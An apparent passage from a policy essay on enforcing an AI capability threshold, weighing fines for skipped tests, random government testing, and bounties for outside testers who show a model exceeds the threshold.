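Regulators could require the test. A missing test is much easier to notice than a hidden capability, so the penalty can be far smaller. If the regulator always notices and there is no other fine, a penalty above €5.6 million is enough to deter developers from skipping the test. The €70 million fine also costs a developer that doesn't know whether its model is above the threshold €5.6 million on average, because it applies only 8% of the time.

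But the small penalty ensures only that the developer runs the tests the rule describes. Polinsky and Shavell give two examples of how limited such rules tend to be. American bicycle makers have to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one. Mattress makers have to test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but no longer. Similarly, a rule that fixed M's token budget would not require the developer to test M with a larger one.

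Economists have therefore looked at combining tests with liability. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. When testing is cheap, adding liability for the harm that an algorithm causes to others works better. In their May 2026 version, the regulator first decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or has to try it in a controlled setting, then uses what it has learned to permit the release or withdraw the algorithm. One reason they give is that a regulator can't see how risky developers believe their products to be. That is also a weakness of relying on fines for M, since a developer that puts the risk at 5% needs twice the fine of one that puts it at 20%.

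### Government testing

A regulator can also run the test itself. If it thoroughly tested one model in three, chosen at random, the chance of discovery would rise from 40% to 60% and the fine needed would fall to about €37 million. At €2 million per test, this would cost an average of about €0.7 million per model on the market. Staffing may be a bigger problem than money, given the size of the AI Office's evaluation unit.

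Outsiders might respond to government tests by testing less. *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards* (Plambeck and Taylor, 2015) shows that testing by a regulator crowds out testing by competitors and can reduce companies' efforts to comply. If M's chance of discovery by outsiders fell from 40% to 30%, government tests would still bring the overall chance to 53%, and the fine needed would be €45 million. Government tests would fail to raise the overall chance above 40% only if the chance of discovery by outsiders fell to 10%.

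Plambeck and Taylor's alternative is for the regulator to test only when a competitor brings evidence of a violation. They find that this works in industries with a moderate number of competitors, each with a strong brand and high quality. The leading AI developers fit that description fairly well. In Plambeck and Taylor's economic model, however, competitors test each other's products because they can get a rival's product blocked from sale. Reclassifying M would only raise its developer's costs, so a rival would gain less from testing it.

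### Bounties for outsiders

A bounty could supply that missing motive by paying anyone who shows that a model is above the threshold. Suppose an outside test costs €500,000 and detects 80% of models above the threshold, and an untested model has a 20% chance of being above it. A tester would then have a 16% chance of success and would need a bounty of about €3.1 million to break even.

If the developer has published its methods, outsiders can also see where to look. After a quick test with a low score, the chance that the model is above the threshold is still about 18%, and the bounty has to exceed €3.4 million to attract testers. After a thorough test with a low score, the chance is under 5%, and the bounty has to exceed €13 million. A bounty of €5 million would therefore attract testers only to the models that developers had tested badly. It would raise the chance of discovery for an untested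 model to at least 80%, which would reduce the fine needed to €20 million.

Outside testers also need protection from lawsuits and from account closures by developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends both protections for good-faith testers who disclose findings responsibly and don't misuse sensitive information. Developers can promise much of this protection by contract before any legislature acts.

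Testers should receive the bounty only if the regulator has reproduced their result on new tasks. Otherwise they could submit their luckiest run and collect €5 million for a result that was due to chance. They should also send their method to the regulator in confidence, because a public contest to make M better at hacking would reveal the winning technique to anyone who wanted to use it.
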